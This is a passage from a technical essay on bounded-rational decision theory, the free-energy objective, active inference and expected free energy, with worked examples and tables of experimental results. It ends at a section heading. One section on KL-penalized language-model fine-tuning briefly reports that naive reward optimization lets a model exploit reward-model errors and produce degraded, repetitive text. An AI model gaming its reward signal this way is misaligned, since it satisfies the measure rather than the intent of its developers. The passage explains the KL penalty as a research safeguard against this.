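With a uniform prior, $P^*$ is the target model $Q_u$. In the running example with $\alpha=1$, the agent therefore chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Its expected utility is 1.43, it pays for 0.21 bits, and 1.22 remains. Choosing $c$ for certain would cost $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits and leave only 0.42. As bits get cheaper, the agent buys more of them:

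| Scale α | Expected utility | Information cost (bits) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.23 | 0.06 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.21 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.62 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.93 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| very large | 2.00 | 1.58 | 2.00 |

In the first row the agent keeps its prior policy, and in the last it is a perfect maximizer.

The net value is also the agent's certainty equivalent for the whole decision, which is the utility of a sure outcome it would accept instead of choosing. At $\alpha=1$ the agent does better to take a sure 1.3 than to choose among $a$, $b$ and $c$, even though choosing would yield 1.43 on average. Gottwald and Braun (2019) point out in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* that an agent that decides in two stages should therefore judge the first stage by the second stage's net value, not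 by the second stage's expected utility.

For a fixed set of options and a uniform prior, the objective equals expected utility plus the entropy bonus, minus a constant that depends on the number of options. With $\alpha=1$, expected utility plus the entropy bonus is 4 for a corridor with eight doors, each worth 1, and 3 for a corridor with four such doors. The free-energy objective is 1 for both. The prior policy also solves the problem of splitting outcomes. If $a$ turns out to cover eight states and they share its prior probability of 1/3, the total probability of $a$ stays at 1/7.

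### Why the price is in bits

Ortega and Braun derive the cost from three axioms about narrowing a set of possibilities $B$ to a smaller set $A$. The cost depends only on the conditional probability $p$ of $A$ given $B$, it is higher when $p$ is lower, and the costs of successive steps add up. If $f(p)$ is the cost, the last axiom requires $f(pq)=f(p)+f(q)$, and the only decreasing functions with this property are

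$$f(p)=-\frac1\alpha\log_2 p.$$

Narrowing eight equally likely options to one has an information cost of $3/\alpha$, whether it happens in one step or in three halvings. A physical analogy supports this. Pushing a gas molecule into a fraction $p$ of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to $-\log p$, so each halving of the volume takes the same work.

Additivity is the most questionable of the axioms. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) picture deliberation as drawing straws at random from a huge, unsorted pile until a long one turns up. Hitting a target of probability $p$ takes $1/p$ draws on average, and they set the cost proportional to the logarithm of that number. But every draw takes time. Finding one straw in a million takes a thousand times as many draws as finding one in a thousand, while the cost in bits only doubles,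 from about 10 to about 20. If time is the scarce resource, the formula greatly understates the cost of a thorough search. Ortega and Braun left for later work the question of how their cost relates to the time and memory that algorithms use.

Gottwald and Braun drop the requirement that costs be additive. They count as a cost any measure that rises whenever probability moves from options that are less likely, relative to the prior, to options that are more likely. Many divergences qualify, but the KL divergence is the only additive one, up to a constant factor. For f-divergences, a large class, they prove that the cost of deciding in one step is at least as high as the cost of deciding in several. The number of wasted draws follows this pattern. Finding one option in eight wastes seven draws on average, while halving the options three times wastes an average of one draw per halving, provided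 the searcher can tell which half contains the target. Gottwald and Braun suggest that the KL divergence may be the part of the cost that no better search can remove, but they leave open the conditions under which this holds.

They also prove that as $\alpha$ increases from 0, every cost in their general sense increases for the policies $P^*$, not just the KL divergence. This makes the choice of cost less critical, because a higher $\alpha$ means more deliberation on any of these measures, even if bits are the wrong unit for the cost of deliberation.

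### An agent that runs out of time

If an agent had to maximize $F$ explicitly, it would face a harder problem than the original one, which it already lacked the resources to solve. It would then have to account for the resources used to solve the harder problem too. Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by assuming that the agent doesn't know its own limits. It tries to maximize utility until something interrupts it, and only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off.

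A simple procedure selects options with exactly the optimal probabilities. The agent draws an option from its prior policy, accepts it with probability $2^{\alpha(u(x)-u_{\max})}$, and otherwise draws again. This is the filter from planning as inference, applied to single options. In the running example with $\alpha=1$, the agent accepts $c$ always, $b$ half the time and $a$ a quarter of the time, so it needs $12/7\approx 1.71$ draws on average. Ortega and colleagues simulated the procedure with a million options and found that the number of draws grew roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. The number of options doesn't affect the average number of draws as long as the distribution of utilities stays the same. The agent must know the highest attainable utility, or at least an upper bound on it.

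The logarithm of 1.71 is 0.78 bits, not 0.21. The 2015 paper accounts for the difference by splitting the cost of the search in two:

$$0.78 = 0.57 + 0.21.$$

The first part is the average shortfall from the best utility, and the second is the KL divergence. In this derivation the shortfall is itself a search cost, because the authors define utility as a constant minus the cost of settling on a particular option. This definition simplifies the algebra, but it weakens the derivation as an argument about agents whose utilities are not defined by search costs. Gottwald and Braun keep utility and cost separate by starting from an arbitrary utility function and adding a limit on cost.

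Ortega and Braun also compare $\alpha$ to the number of draws made by an agent that keeps the best option it has seen. They prove that the two distributions approach each other exponentially fast as $\alpha$ grows. But both become concentrated on the best option, so we learn little from the theorem about small $\alpha$, where the limits on the agent matter most. In the running example, though, keeping the better of two random draws is nearly optimal at $\alpha=1$. It gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and its net value is 1.21, just below the optimum of 1.22.

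### Pessimists and imaginary adversaries

The same formula works for negative $\alpha$, except that $P^*$ now minimizes $F$. At $\alpha=-1$, the probabilities of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the certainty equivalent is 0.78. As $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, the certainty equivalent falls to 0, the worst utility. Ortega and Braun call an actor who chooses this way "anti-rational". A negative $\alpha$ is more useful when $P_0$ describes events outside the agent's control. It then represents a pessimistic agent that expects the environment to work against it.

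An agent can have one scale for its own choices and another for the environment. The environment's scale acts as $\lambda$ does in planning as inference, where positive values made the planner optimistic about chance outcomes. If the environment's scale goes to minus infinity and the agent's own goes to plus infinity, the agent prepares for the worst case, as in the minimax rule of game theory.

Moderate pessimism can explain a pattern in human choices that Daniel Ellsberg found. One box holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. When black wins, most people bet on the box with known contents, and most keep the same bet when white wins instead. No single set of beliefs about the second box justifies both bets, so they violate the standard theory of subjective expected utility. Leonard Savage, who formulated that theory, was among those who violated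 it. If a win is worth one util, all 101 possible mixtures are equally likely, and $\alpha=-1$ is applied to the choice of mixture, then the unknown box is worth 0.47 for either color, compared with 0.5 for the known box.

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, found an adversary even where $\alpha$ is positive. After the agent has chosen its policy, an imaginary opponent attaches a cost $C(x)$ to each option and pays a penalty that grows exponentially with the cost. With the penalty scaled so that zero costs are free, their result is

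$$F(P)=\min_C\left[\sum_x P(x)\bigl(u(x)-C(x)\bigr)+\frac{1}{\alpha\ln 2}\Bigl(\sum_x P_0(x)\,2^{\alpha C(x)}-1\Bigr)\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $C(x)=\tfrac1\alpha\log_2\frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)}$. The opponent's cost is positive for options that the agent chooses more often than its prior would, and negative for options it chooses less often. If the agent always picks $c$, the cost is 1.58 and the agent nets 0.42. If it follows the best policy at $\alpha=1$, the costs for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are −1.22, −0.22 and 0.78, so every option nets the same amount, 1.22. Such indifference is typical of equilibrium in game theory, where players randomize so that opponents can't exploit them.

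This adversary reacts to the agent's policy, while the pessimist's environment controls the outcome. The adversary's appearance in the algebra does not show that agents with limited resources face a real one. Ortega and Lee note that other penalties on the policy can be rewritten in the same way, and that without a penalty the adversary has no power.

### From a unit to a resource

An expected utility maximizer does not aim to match its choices to $Q_u$, and $\alpha$ is only a choice of units. A bounded agent with a uniform prior does choose according to $Q_u$, and $\alpha$ describes how much it can deliberate, so any value given for $\alpha$ could be wrong and needs evidence.

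Choices reveal only the product of $\alpha$ and utility, because doubling all utilities and halving $\alpha$ leaves every probability unchanged. An experimenter can still measure changes in $\alpha$ by keeping the payoffs fixed and varying the time allowed. The model then predicts that more time multiplies all log-odds, measured relative to the prior, by the same factor. If these log-odds for $b$ and $c$ against $a$ are 1 and 2 bits with plenty of time, and less time reduces the first to 0.5 bits, it should reduce the second to 1 bit.

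The test also requires knowing the prior policy independently of the observed choices. Otherwise, whatever utilities and $\alpha$ one picks, one can find a prior that fits the observed choice probabilities perfectly, by dividing each probability by $2^{\alpha u(x)}$ and normalizing. This freedom also weakens Ortega and Braun's reply to an old criticism. With equal priors, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, so someone who takes a car or a red bus equally often would take the car only a third of the time once a blue bus, identical except for its color, was added. They reply that a new option may change the prior or $\alpha$. Splitting the red bus's prior probability between the two buses does keep the car at one half, but if the prior can be adjusted for every new set of options, the theory predicts very little.

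Most experiments on people have varied the time available for a decision. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016), subjects solved a series of combinatorial puzzles under different time limits, and the model closely matched the gradual shift in their choices. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* describes a reaching task that varied the planning time and the probabilities of the targets. With less time, people achieved lower expected utility and processed less information. They also adapted the precision of their movements to each target's probability, which suggests that they had learned a prior.

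*From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* used a classification task with three features. People relied mainly on the first feature in the fast condition and also weighed the other two when they had more time. The model captured this change. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, 99 online participants paid less attention to value under time pressure and repeated past choices more often. This looks like falling back on a prior policy, although the experiment did not directly test the free-energy formula.

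These results support the general idea that processing information is costly more than they support the KL divergence as the measure of that cost, because almost any theory in which thinking takes time predicts worse choices under time pressure. A decisive test would check whether all log-odds scale by the same factor, or would compare the KL divergence with the other costs that Gottwald and Braun allow.

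### Language models with a KL penalty

Developers of language models use the same objective for a different reason. A common way to fine-tune a model is to let it generate text, score the text with a reward model trained on human preferences, and adjust the language model to raise the score. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, explain that doing this naively can exploit errors in the reward model, degrade the text and make it repetitive. Developers therefore often subtract $1/\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the original model. Korbak and colleagues had already linked such training to a fixed target distribution in 2022. For an output $s$ with reward $r(s)$, the optimum is

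$$P^*(s)=\frac{P_0(s)\,2^{\alpha r(s)}}{Z_0},$$

where $P_0$ is the original model.

An output a hundred times rarer than another under the original model needs $6.6/\alpha$ more reward to become equally probable, and one with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. So gibberish that scores well remains rare unless its score is very high. The developers choose $\alpha$ to reflect how far they trust the reward model. It doesn't measure how much computation the language model can do. Training only approximates the optimum.

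Zhao and colleagues also found a use for negative $\alpha$. As training succeeds, bad outputs become rare, so the model gets few chances to unlearn them. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to sample from a distribution proportional to $P(s)\,2^{-\alpha r(s)}$, where $P$ is the current model, and then lowers the probability of those samples. They first tested it by having DistilGPT2, a small language model, continue "This man is a" with two tokens (words or pieces of words). This let them calculate the total probability of outputs from a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe brought it much lower at nearly the same average reward. Because RePULSe needs about twice as many samples per update, they gave it half as many updates in their main comparisons. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward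 and the probability of bad outputs.

### When the update is a Bayesian posterior

The formula for $P^*$ looks like Bayes' rule, with $2^{\alpha u(x)}$ as the likelihood, and Gottwald and Braun show that Bayes' rule is a special case of it. With $N$ observations, the Bayesian posterior is the best policy for $\alpha=N$ if the utility of a hypothesis is its average log-likelihood per observation.

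Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, asks when the converse holds, so that an update driven by reward is literally a posterior. Let one fixed joint distribution cover a context $y$, an outcome $x$ and a signal $z$. He requires the updated policy to equal $P(x|y,z)$ in that same distribution. It follows that

$$\alpha\bigl[r_z(x|y)+V(x,y,z)-V(y,z)\bigr]=\log_2\frac{P(x|y,z)}{P(x|y)},$$

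where $r_z$ is the reward associated with the signal and $V$ is the value of what follows. The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the signal raises or lowers the probability of $x$. Reward then has no existence independent of evidence.

In the running example, a signal that occurs with probability 1/4 after $a$, 1/2 after $b$ and always after $c$ turns the uniform prior into 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The base-2 log-ratios of posterior to prior are −1.22, −0.22 and 0.78. With $\alpha=1$ and no later value, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 produce these log-ratios, as do rewards of 5, 6 and 7. Ortega proves that the posterior fixes reward plus later value only up to a constant for each combination of context and signal. A model's answers to two prompts therefore can't show which prompt brings more reward overall. If $V$ is given only up to the same choice of $\alpha$,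 the unit of reward is undetermined too.

We can always match a single update on a finite set by inventing a suitable signal. Planning as inference does this with its optimality variable. The requirement becomes restrictive when the joint distribution is fixed in advance, because the posteriors, averaged over all signals, must equal the prior. In the example, the signal occurs with probability 7/12. When it does not occur, the probabilities become 3/5, 2/5 and 0, so the agent must move away from $c$. An agent that moves towards $c$ whatever signal it receives is not updating by Bayes' rule from that prior.

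Ortega adds a second requirement, that value depend only on what is known and not on the order in which it was learned. This yields

$$r_z(x|y)-V(y,z)=r_x(z|y)-V(x,y),$$

so the rewards for learning $x$ after $z$ constrain those for learning $z$ after $x$. Both requirements are strong, and he presents them as assumptions beyond the KL penalty. For a language model, the first would hold if some text $z$ in the prompt made the original model answer exactly as the trained model does without it. Nothing in KL-penalized training guarantees that such a text exists.

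## Active inference: preferences written as predictions

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposes a theory called active inference, which has no separate reward or utility function. An agent has a model of how the world produces its observations and a prior distribution over the observations it will get. This prior also serves as its preferences, so the agent acts to get the observations it expects. For example, an animal that assigns high probability to a body temperature near 37 degrees will shiver or look for shade when it senses a different temperature.

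James Fox commented on Wentworth's post that its proposal was very close to Friston's framework, and Matt MacDermott worked out how the formulas correspond.

### Free energy for beliefs and free energy for plans

Active inference uses two quantities with the name free energy. Variational free energy fits beliefs to an observation that has already arrived. Let $P(o,s)$ be the agent's model of an observation $o$ and a hidden state $s$, and let $b(s)$ be its belief about the state. Then

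$$F(b)=\sum_s b(s)\log_2\frac{b(s)}{P(o,s)}=D\bigl(b\,\|\,P(\cdot\,|\,o)\bigr)-\log_2 P(o).$$

The last term is the code length of the observation under the model, which doesn't depend on the belief. The divergence measures how far the belief is from the Bayesian posterior, so minimizing $F$ gives the posterior. Suppose a rat thinks food is equally likely to be in the left or right arm of a maze. It then sees a cue that points left and is correct 75% of the time. The cue has a code length of 1 bit. If the rat still gives each arm a probability of 1/2, $F$ is 1.21 bits. If it raises the probability of the left arm to 3/4, $F$ falls to 1 bit.

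Expected free energy scores plans, whose observations have yet to arrive. For a plan $\theta$, let $P_\theta$ be the agent's predictions and $Q_u(o)$ its distribution over preferred observations. In bits, the definition that Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) give in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* is

$$G(\theta)=-\sum_o P_\theta(o)\log_2 Q_u(o)\;-\;\sum_o P_\theta(o)\,D\bigl(P_\theta(s\,|\,o)\,\|\,P_\theta(s)\bigr).$$

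The first term is the expected code length of the observations in a code built for the preferred ones. The second subtracts the expected information gain $I(\theta)$, the number of bits the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. Lower scores are better. If the agent is also unsure about fixed features of the world, such as the layout of a maze, the formula also subtracts the expected information gain about those features, called novelty.

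Variational and expected free energy both differ from the free energy of bounded rationality. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, trace the bounded-rational kind to a trade-off between energy and uncertainty, as in thermodynamics. The variational kind measures the error of beliefs or policies against a reference model. It entered models of perception through the Helmholtz machine, a neural network from 1995. The two kinds look alike because $F(b)$ can be written as the average of $-\log_2 P(o,s)$ minus the entropy of $b$. But the weight on the entropy has to be 1, because with any other weight the best belief is generally not the posterior. In bounded rationality the corresponding weight is the penalty on deliberation, and it can take any positive value. Expected free energy also differs in that it rewards each bit of information the agent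 expects to learn, whereas bounded rationality penalizes each bit the policy uses.

### Utility under another name

MacDermott pointed out that the first term of $G$ is the quantity in Wentworth's identity. The plan takes the place of the choice, and the distribution over preferred observations takes the place of the target model. Substituting the identity gives

$$G(\theta)=\log_2 Z-\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}(\theta)-I(\theta),$$

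so minimizing expected free energy means maximizing expected utility plus $1/\alpha$ times the expected information gain. (MacDermott's comment has a plus sign before the information term. Friston and colleagues have a minus sign, without which the agent would avoid learning.) He also attached a slide from one of Friston's talks, which notes that expected free energy without the information term is expected utility.

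MacDermott adds that Friston often constructs the prior by exponentiating a utility function, for example in a task where a rat looks for food in a T-shaped maze. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, do the same for a T-maze with five locations. They assign a score of 2 to ending in the arm with food and 0 to ending anywhere else. Exponentiating with base $e$ and normalizing gives the food arm a probability of 65 percent and each other location about 9 percent. In the terms used here, food is worth one util and $\alpha$ is 2.89.

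The modeller in this case still uses utility. Someone decided how good each location is and turned the scores into probabilities, and the formula then takes the logarithms of those probabilities. Conversely, any prior that gives every observation a positive probability defines a utility function. The prior also adds a scale. In Wentworth's identity $\alpha$ is a choice of units, but in $G$ it determines how information trades off against utility, with one bit worth $1/\alpha$ utils.

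Suppose a rat has one move left before an experiment ends. It can eat a crumb worth half a util, or look at a cue that shows which arm holds food, though it has no time left to reach that food. An expected utility maximizer eats the crumb. Under expected free energy, the crumb improves the score by $\alpha/2$ bits and the cue improves it by 1 bit, so the rat looks at the cue if $\alpha$ is below 2. Two rats with the same preferences but different values of $\alpha$ can therefore act differently.

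Calling the prior a prediction is also misleading, because it can differ from what the agent should forecast. A rat that picks an arm without looking at the cue should predict food half the time, but its preference prior still puts 65 percent on the arm with food, so both numbers can't be its forecast of where it will end up. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues stress that the preferences are not part of the agent's model of the world, although some earlier papers equate the two. They treat the preferences as a separate target distribution, which is also how Wentworth treats his second model.

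### The dark room

In his review of Wentworth's post, Leon Lang asked why agents that try to avoid surprise wouldn't shut themselves in a dark room where nothing happens. He suggested, though he wasn't sure he believed it, that people might start out by predicting a desirable world, with a prediction algorithm so weak that it can only become accurate by changing the world.

Friston and his co-authors anticipated the objection in *Reinforcement learning or active inference*, in a passage quoted on the LessWrong page *God Help Us, Let's Try to Understand Friston on Free Energy*. They accepted it in one sense as "a nice description of going to bed", but replied that the world doesn't let anyone stay in the dark for long.

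The formula gives a more direct answer. A dark room has low entropy, but the first term of $G$ is expected code length, which depends on the preferences. Let the dark room be outcome $a$ in the running example, with a preferred probability of 1/7. Staying there has zero entropy but an expected code length of 2.81 bits. An even chance of $b$ or $c$ has one bit of entropy but an expected code length of only 1.31 bits. The information term also counts against the dark room, because there is nothing to learn in it.

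This answer works only if experience doesn't change the agent's preferences. After a month of data from a dark room, an ordinary predictive model would predict darkness, and an agent that used those predictions as its preferences would therefore prefer to stay. Active inference normally avoids this by keeping the preference prior fixed while the agent's other beliefs change. The objection therefore fails against the theory as modellers apply it, but it shows that prediction alone can't supply an agent's goals.

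### Whether the information term follows from the theory

Supporters present the information term as an advantage over reinforcement learning. According to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), active inference covers both expected utility theory and the Bayesian design of experiments, and removes the need for ad hoc exploration bonuses. This is an advantage only if the information term is better justified than a bonus.

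The most obvious way to extend variational free energy to the future doesn't produce it. Take the average of $F$ over the observations that a plan might bring, let the agent form the correct posterior after each, and replace the model's probability for the observation with the preferred one. The divergence is then zero, and only the expected code length remains. To get $G$, one has to replace the belief after the observation with the belief before it:

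$$G(\theta)=\sum_{o,s}P_\theta(o,s)\log_2\frac{P_\theta(s)}{P_\theta(s\,|\,o)\,Q_u(o)}.$$

The substitution turns an objective without curiosity into one with it. It may produce good behavior, but minimizing variational free energy doesn't require it.

Champion and colleagues looked for a single definition from which four common formulas for expected free energy would follow. One of the four is the risk over observations plus the ambiguity:

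$$G(\theta)=D\bigl(P_\theta(o)\,\|\,Q_u(o)\bigr)+H_\theta(o\,|\,s).$$

This equals the earlier formula because the information gain is the entropy of the observations minus their average entropy once the state is known. All four formulas follow from this definition if the target distribution links states to observations the same way the agent's model does. However, they found no rigorous justification for the definition in the literature. A definition based on the risk over states has one, but only two of the four formulas follow from it.

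The condition on the target distribution also limits the preferences an agent can have. Suppose a light is green with probability 3/4 when a machine works and 1/4 when it is broken. Whatever probabilities the target distribution gives to the machine's two states, the probability of green must be between 1/4 and 3/4. A preferred probability of 0.9 for green therefore violates the condition, even though it is otherwise a valid preference.

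If the agent always sees the exact state, the ambiguity term in the formula with risk and ambiguity is zero, and $G$ is just the KL divergence from the target model. The agent then literally tries to make the world look like the model, so in the running example it would rather reproduce the target model than get $c$ for certain. The formula counts the information gained by observing a random outcome in that outcome's favor, even though the agent could have avoided the uncertainty by choosing $c$.

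### Preferences in a prior or in a likelihood

Control as inference puts value into the likelihood of its optimality variable, while active inference puts it into a prior over outcomes. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley compared the two frameworks in 2020 and concluded that this is their main difference.

The choice between control as inference and a preference prior matters when outcomes depend on chance. In control as inference with fixed dynamics, the dynamics cancel out of the objective, leaving a bonus only for randomness in the policy. A preference prior contains no dynamics to cancel, so the objective also includes a bonus for randomness in the world.

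In the earlier example, control as inference with fixed dynamics values the safe action at 1 and the risky one, which has a one-in-four chance of paying off, at 0.75. If the agent sees the result, expected free energy adds 0.81 bits to the risky action's score for the uncertainty that the result resolves. With $\alpha=1$ the risky action then scores 1.56 and the safe one 1. The agent takes the risk whenever $\alpha$ is below about 3.2. Conditioning on success also favored the risky action, but raising $\alpha$ made that mistake worse, while under expected free energy raising $\alpha$ above this threshold removes it.

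In return, the information term in active inference can make an agent try an unfamiliar action to find out what it does. Control as inference leaves this out, and O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that an entropy bonus can't be relied on to produce this kind of exploration.

### Expected free energy from ordinary inference

Algorithms for expected free energy usually score each plan separately or search a tree of possible futures. Nuijten and colleagues proved that minimizing ordinary variational free energy can do the same job if one adds suitable factors to the model. Write $a$ for a sequence of actions, $s$ and $o$ for the resulting states and observations, $m$ for unknown fixed features of the world, and $q$ for the agent's beliefs about all of these. Besides a preference prior, which here applies to states, the model gets three "epistemic priors":

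$$\tilde p(a)\propto 2^{H(s|a)},\qquad \tilde p(s)\propto 2^{-H(o|s,m)},\qquad \tilde p(o,s)\propto 2^{D(q(m|o,s)\,\|\,q(m|s))}.$$

The first makes plans more probable if they can lead to many different states. The second favors states with clear observations, and the third favors observations that reveal something about $m$. Variational free energy contains the negative logarithm of every factor, so the three exponents become terms of $G$. The total is

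$$F(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[G(a)]+D(q\,\|\,p)+\text{constant},$$

where $p$ is the agent's model without preferences or epistemic priors. The divergence is the cost of moving beliefs away from that model.

The result places expected free energy within standard inference and allows the use of standard optimization methods. It is weaker as an argument that curiosity follows from inference, because the three priors were chosen to produce the terms needed, and the same method can add almost any cost function to the objective. The priors also depend on beliefs the agent is still inferring, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference starts.

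Nuijten and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In the T-maze, a cue below the junction reveals which arm holds the reward. In the Reactivity Maze, the right goal brings a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1, while a safe state brings 0.33. A cue again reveals the goal, but it costs a step and drops the agent at a random location, so the agent has to react to where it lands. DoorKey requires an agent that sees only the nine squares around it to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The first two tests had 200 episodes each and the third had 100:

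| Method | T-maze, success | Reactivity Maze, mean reward | DoorKey, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 48% | 0.33 | 4% |
| Planning without epistemic priors | 52% | 0.18 | 89% |
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 1.00 | 89% |
| Standard expected free energy, fixed plans | 100% | 0.56 | not possible |
| Sophisticated inference (tree search) | 100% | 0.96 | not possible |

Agents using methods without an information term never visited the cue in either maze. Agents using standard expected free energy went to the cue in only 66 percent of Reactivity Maze episodes, because the method scores fixed sequences of actions and can't account for the agent reacting to what it finds. In DoorKey the epistemic priors didn't change the success rate. The agent sees the key and the door as it moves around, so it doesn't need to go out of its way for information.

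A planner that maximized expected reward over all policies, including those that react to observations, would also visit the cue, because the method with epistemic priors did so and earned the maximum reward of 1 in every episode of both mazes. The results therefore don't show that expected utility maximization fails in these mazes. The methods that failed chose actions based on location and didn't plan for what they would learn from the cue. Friston and colleagues argue that no value function of states can produce information-seeking, since information gain depends on beliefs. That is true of functions of the physical state alone, but a value function can also take the agent's beliefs as input. Exact planning with beliefs often requires too much computation, though, and the strongest practical argument for the information term is that it can be a substitute that requires little.

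### Active inference among the types of inference

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had distinguished types of inference by their entropy terms. Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, added active inference to the list by rewriting the epistemic priors as entropies. In June 2026, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, revised the formula and added a correction for planning. Each type adds the following terms to the variational free energy at every step, and the agent minimizes the total:

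| Type of inference | Added terms |
|---|---|
| Marginal inference | none |
| Cross-entropy planning | $H(a_t\mid s_{t-1})$ |
| Risk-minimizing planning | $H(a_t\mid s_{t-1})-H(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t)$ |
| Active inference, 2025 | $-H(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t)+H(o_t\mid s_t,m)$ |
| Expected-free-energy planning, 2026 | $H(a_t\mid s_{t-1})-H(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t)+2H(o_t\mid s_t,m)-H(o_t\mid s_t)$ |

Marginal inference gives a bonus to random actions, and the term $H(a_t\mid s_{t-1})$ cancels it. If the agent's beliefs also follow the real dynamics, the objective reduces to the expected code length of the states under the preferences. Cross-entropy planning is then Wentworth's objective summed over time, and it maximizes expected reward. If the beliefs don't have to follow the real dynamics, the planner can still treat lucky outcomes as more likely than they are, subject to a penalty, as in Lázaro-Gredilla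 and colleagues' analysis.

The term $-H(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t)$ rewards random outcomes, as in the example of the risky action. The observation terms in the last row can be regrouped as

$$H(o_t\,|\,s_t,m)-\bigl[H(o_t\,|\,s_t)-H(o_t\,|\,s_t,m)\bigr],$$

which is ambiguity minus novelty. The 2025 formula, based on an earlier version of the epistemic priors, has the ambiguity but not the novelty. It also lacks the term that turns inference into planning. Nuijten and Lukashchuk derived a message-passing algorithm from it but ran no experiments. Its cost per step grows with the square of the number of states, whereas a method without this local structure would have a cost that grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

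The June paper tested what each correction contributes, using 1,000 episodes in each of three grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent can switch on a scanner that makes all later readings of the ice nearly exact. In RockSample, it can check or collect three rocks of unknown quality, or leave for a fixed reward. Each check gives one noisy reading. In Wumpus World, it must find gold while avoiding a pit and a monster, and a scan makes its readings more accurate for one step.

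| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, mean reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Cross-entropy planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimizing planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier heuristic without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Expected-free-energy planning | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

Reducing ambiguity was enough in Frozen Lake because the scanner leads to states with permanently clearer observations. Checking a rock doesn't make later observations clearer, so its value is what the agent learns about the rock. Only the method with the novelty term checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7 percent of the good ones. The other methods went straight to the exit.

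As in the mazes, the weaker planners did not plan for what they would learn. A policy that checks rocks earns an average of 4.01, compared with 1 for leaving at once, so exactly maximizing expected reward over such policies would also lead to checking. The experiments therefore compare approximations that are feasible to compute, and the full objective did best among them. However, some of its terms have opposing effects, so the usual convergence guarantees for message passing don't apply, and the researchers had to tune a damping parameter for each environment.

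### What the information term buys

The experiments rewarded information that was useful and quick to obtain. Over a long period of learning, the exploration term also has to shrink at the right speed. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, October 2026) studies this with theorems but no experiments. It compares an active inference agent with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds a bonus based on how uncertain it is about an action's value. The comparison measures regret, the total expected reward that an agent loses compared with one that knows the environment and acts optimally. Both agents have the same beliefs about the dynamics, and their greedy versions differ only in the exploration term.

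After $N$ trials of an action, the error in its estimated value typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, but the expected information from another trial, which the agent counts as a bonus, shrinks faster, like $1/N$. An agent that underestimates the best action after bad luck can therefore have too small a bonus to make it try that action again. Kandemir and Çelikok constructed an environment with four states, two actions and two steps per episode. With probability at least 1/24, the agent plays the best action only a limited number of times, however many episodes follow, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

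Standard active inference chooses actions at random in proportion to their exponentiated scores. It never completely stops taking any action, including the worse ones, so its regret grows at the same rate. Control as inference has this problem too. The credit for resolving random outcomes also doesn't fade with experience, so it can make regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes even if the agent knows the dynamics and rewards from the start.

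Information gain also doesn't depend on the size of the rewards at stake. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' example, one action is known to give 1, and an unknown action either always gives 2 or always gives −2. Trying the unknown action yields one bit of information and an expected reward of 0, so on a single round expected free energy favors it only if $\alpha$ is below 1. Trying it would still yield one bit if the possible rewards were 2,000 and −2,000.

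Kandemir and Çelikok's correction handles both problems. They take the square root of the novelty, multiply it by the range of possible future values and a logarithmic factor, add a smaller term, and drop the credit for resolving random outcomes. In an accurate model, regret then grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The regret bound is still larger than Bayes-UCBVI's by a factor of the square root of the number of states that can follow an action. So with a fixed reward function, information gain brings no advantage in these bounds even after the correction.

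Seeking information about the dynamics does help when goals change in response to the agent's data. Bayes-UCBVI measures uncertainty about the value of one goal, so an adversary who picks goals after seeing the data can make its regret grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The corrected agent's regret still grows only with the square root of that number, because information about the dynamics is useful for every goal. In the hardest environments studied, however, its regret exceeds that for a fixed goal by a factor of about the square root of the number of states. An agent that also learned from the goals it had received could reduce this factor to about the fourth root of the number of states. Active inference can't do this because it holds the preference prior fixed and doesn't treat a new goal as evidence about the world.

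Kandemir and Çelikok also let the agent learn how hidden states produce observations. The agent may then prefer a worse action because it leads to many distinct observations and the agent learns something from each. This is the opposite of the dark-room problem, in which an agent avoids new observations. If the environment has more than about twice as many states as there are episodes, new observations keep coming long enough for regret to grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

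## Whether expected code length measures how much optimization took place

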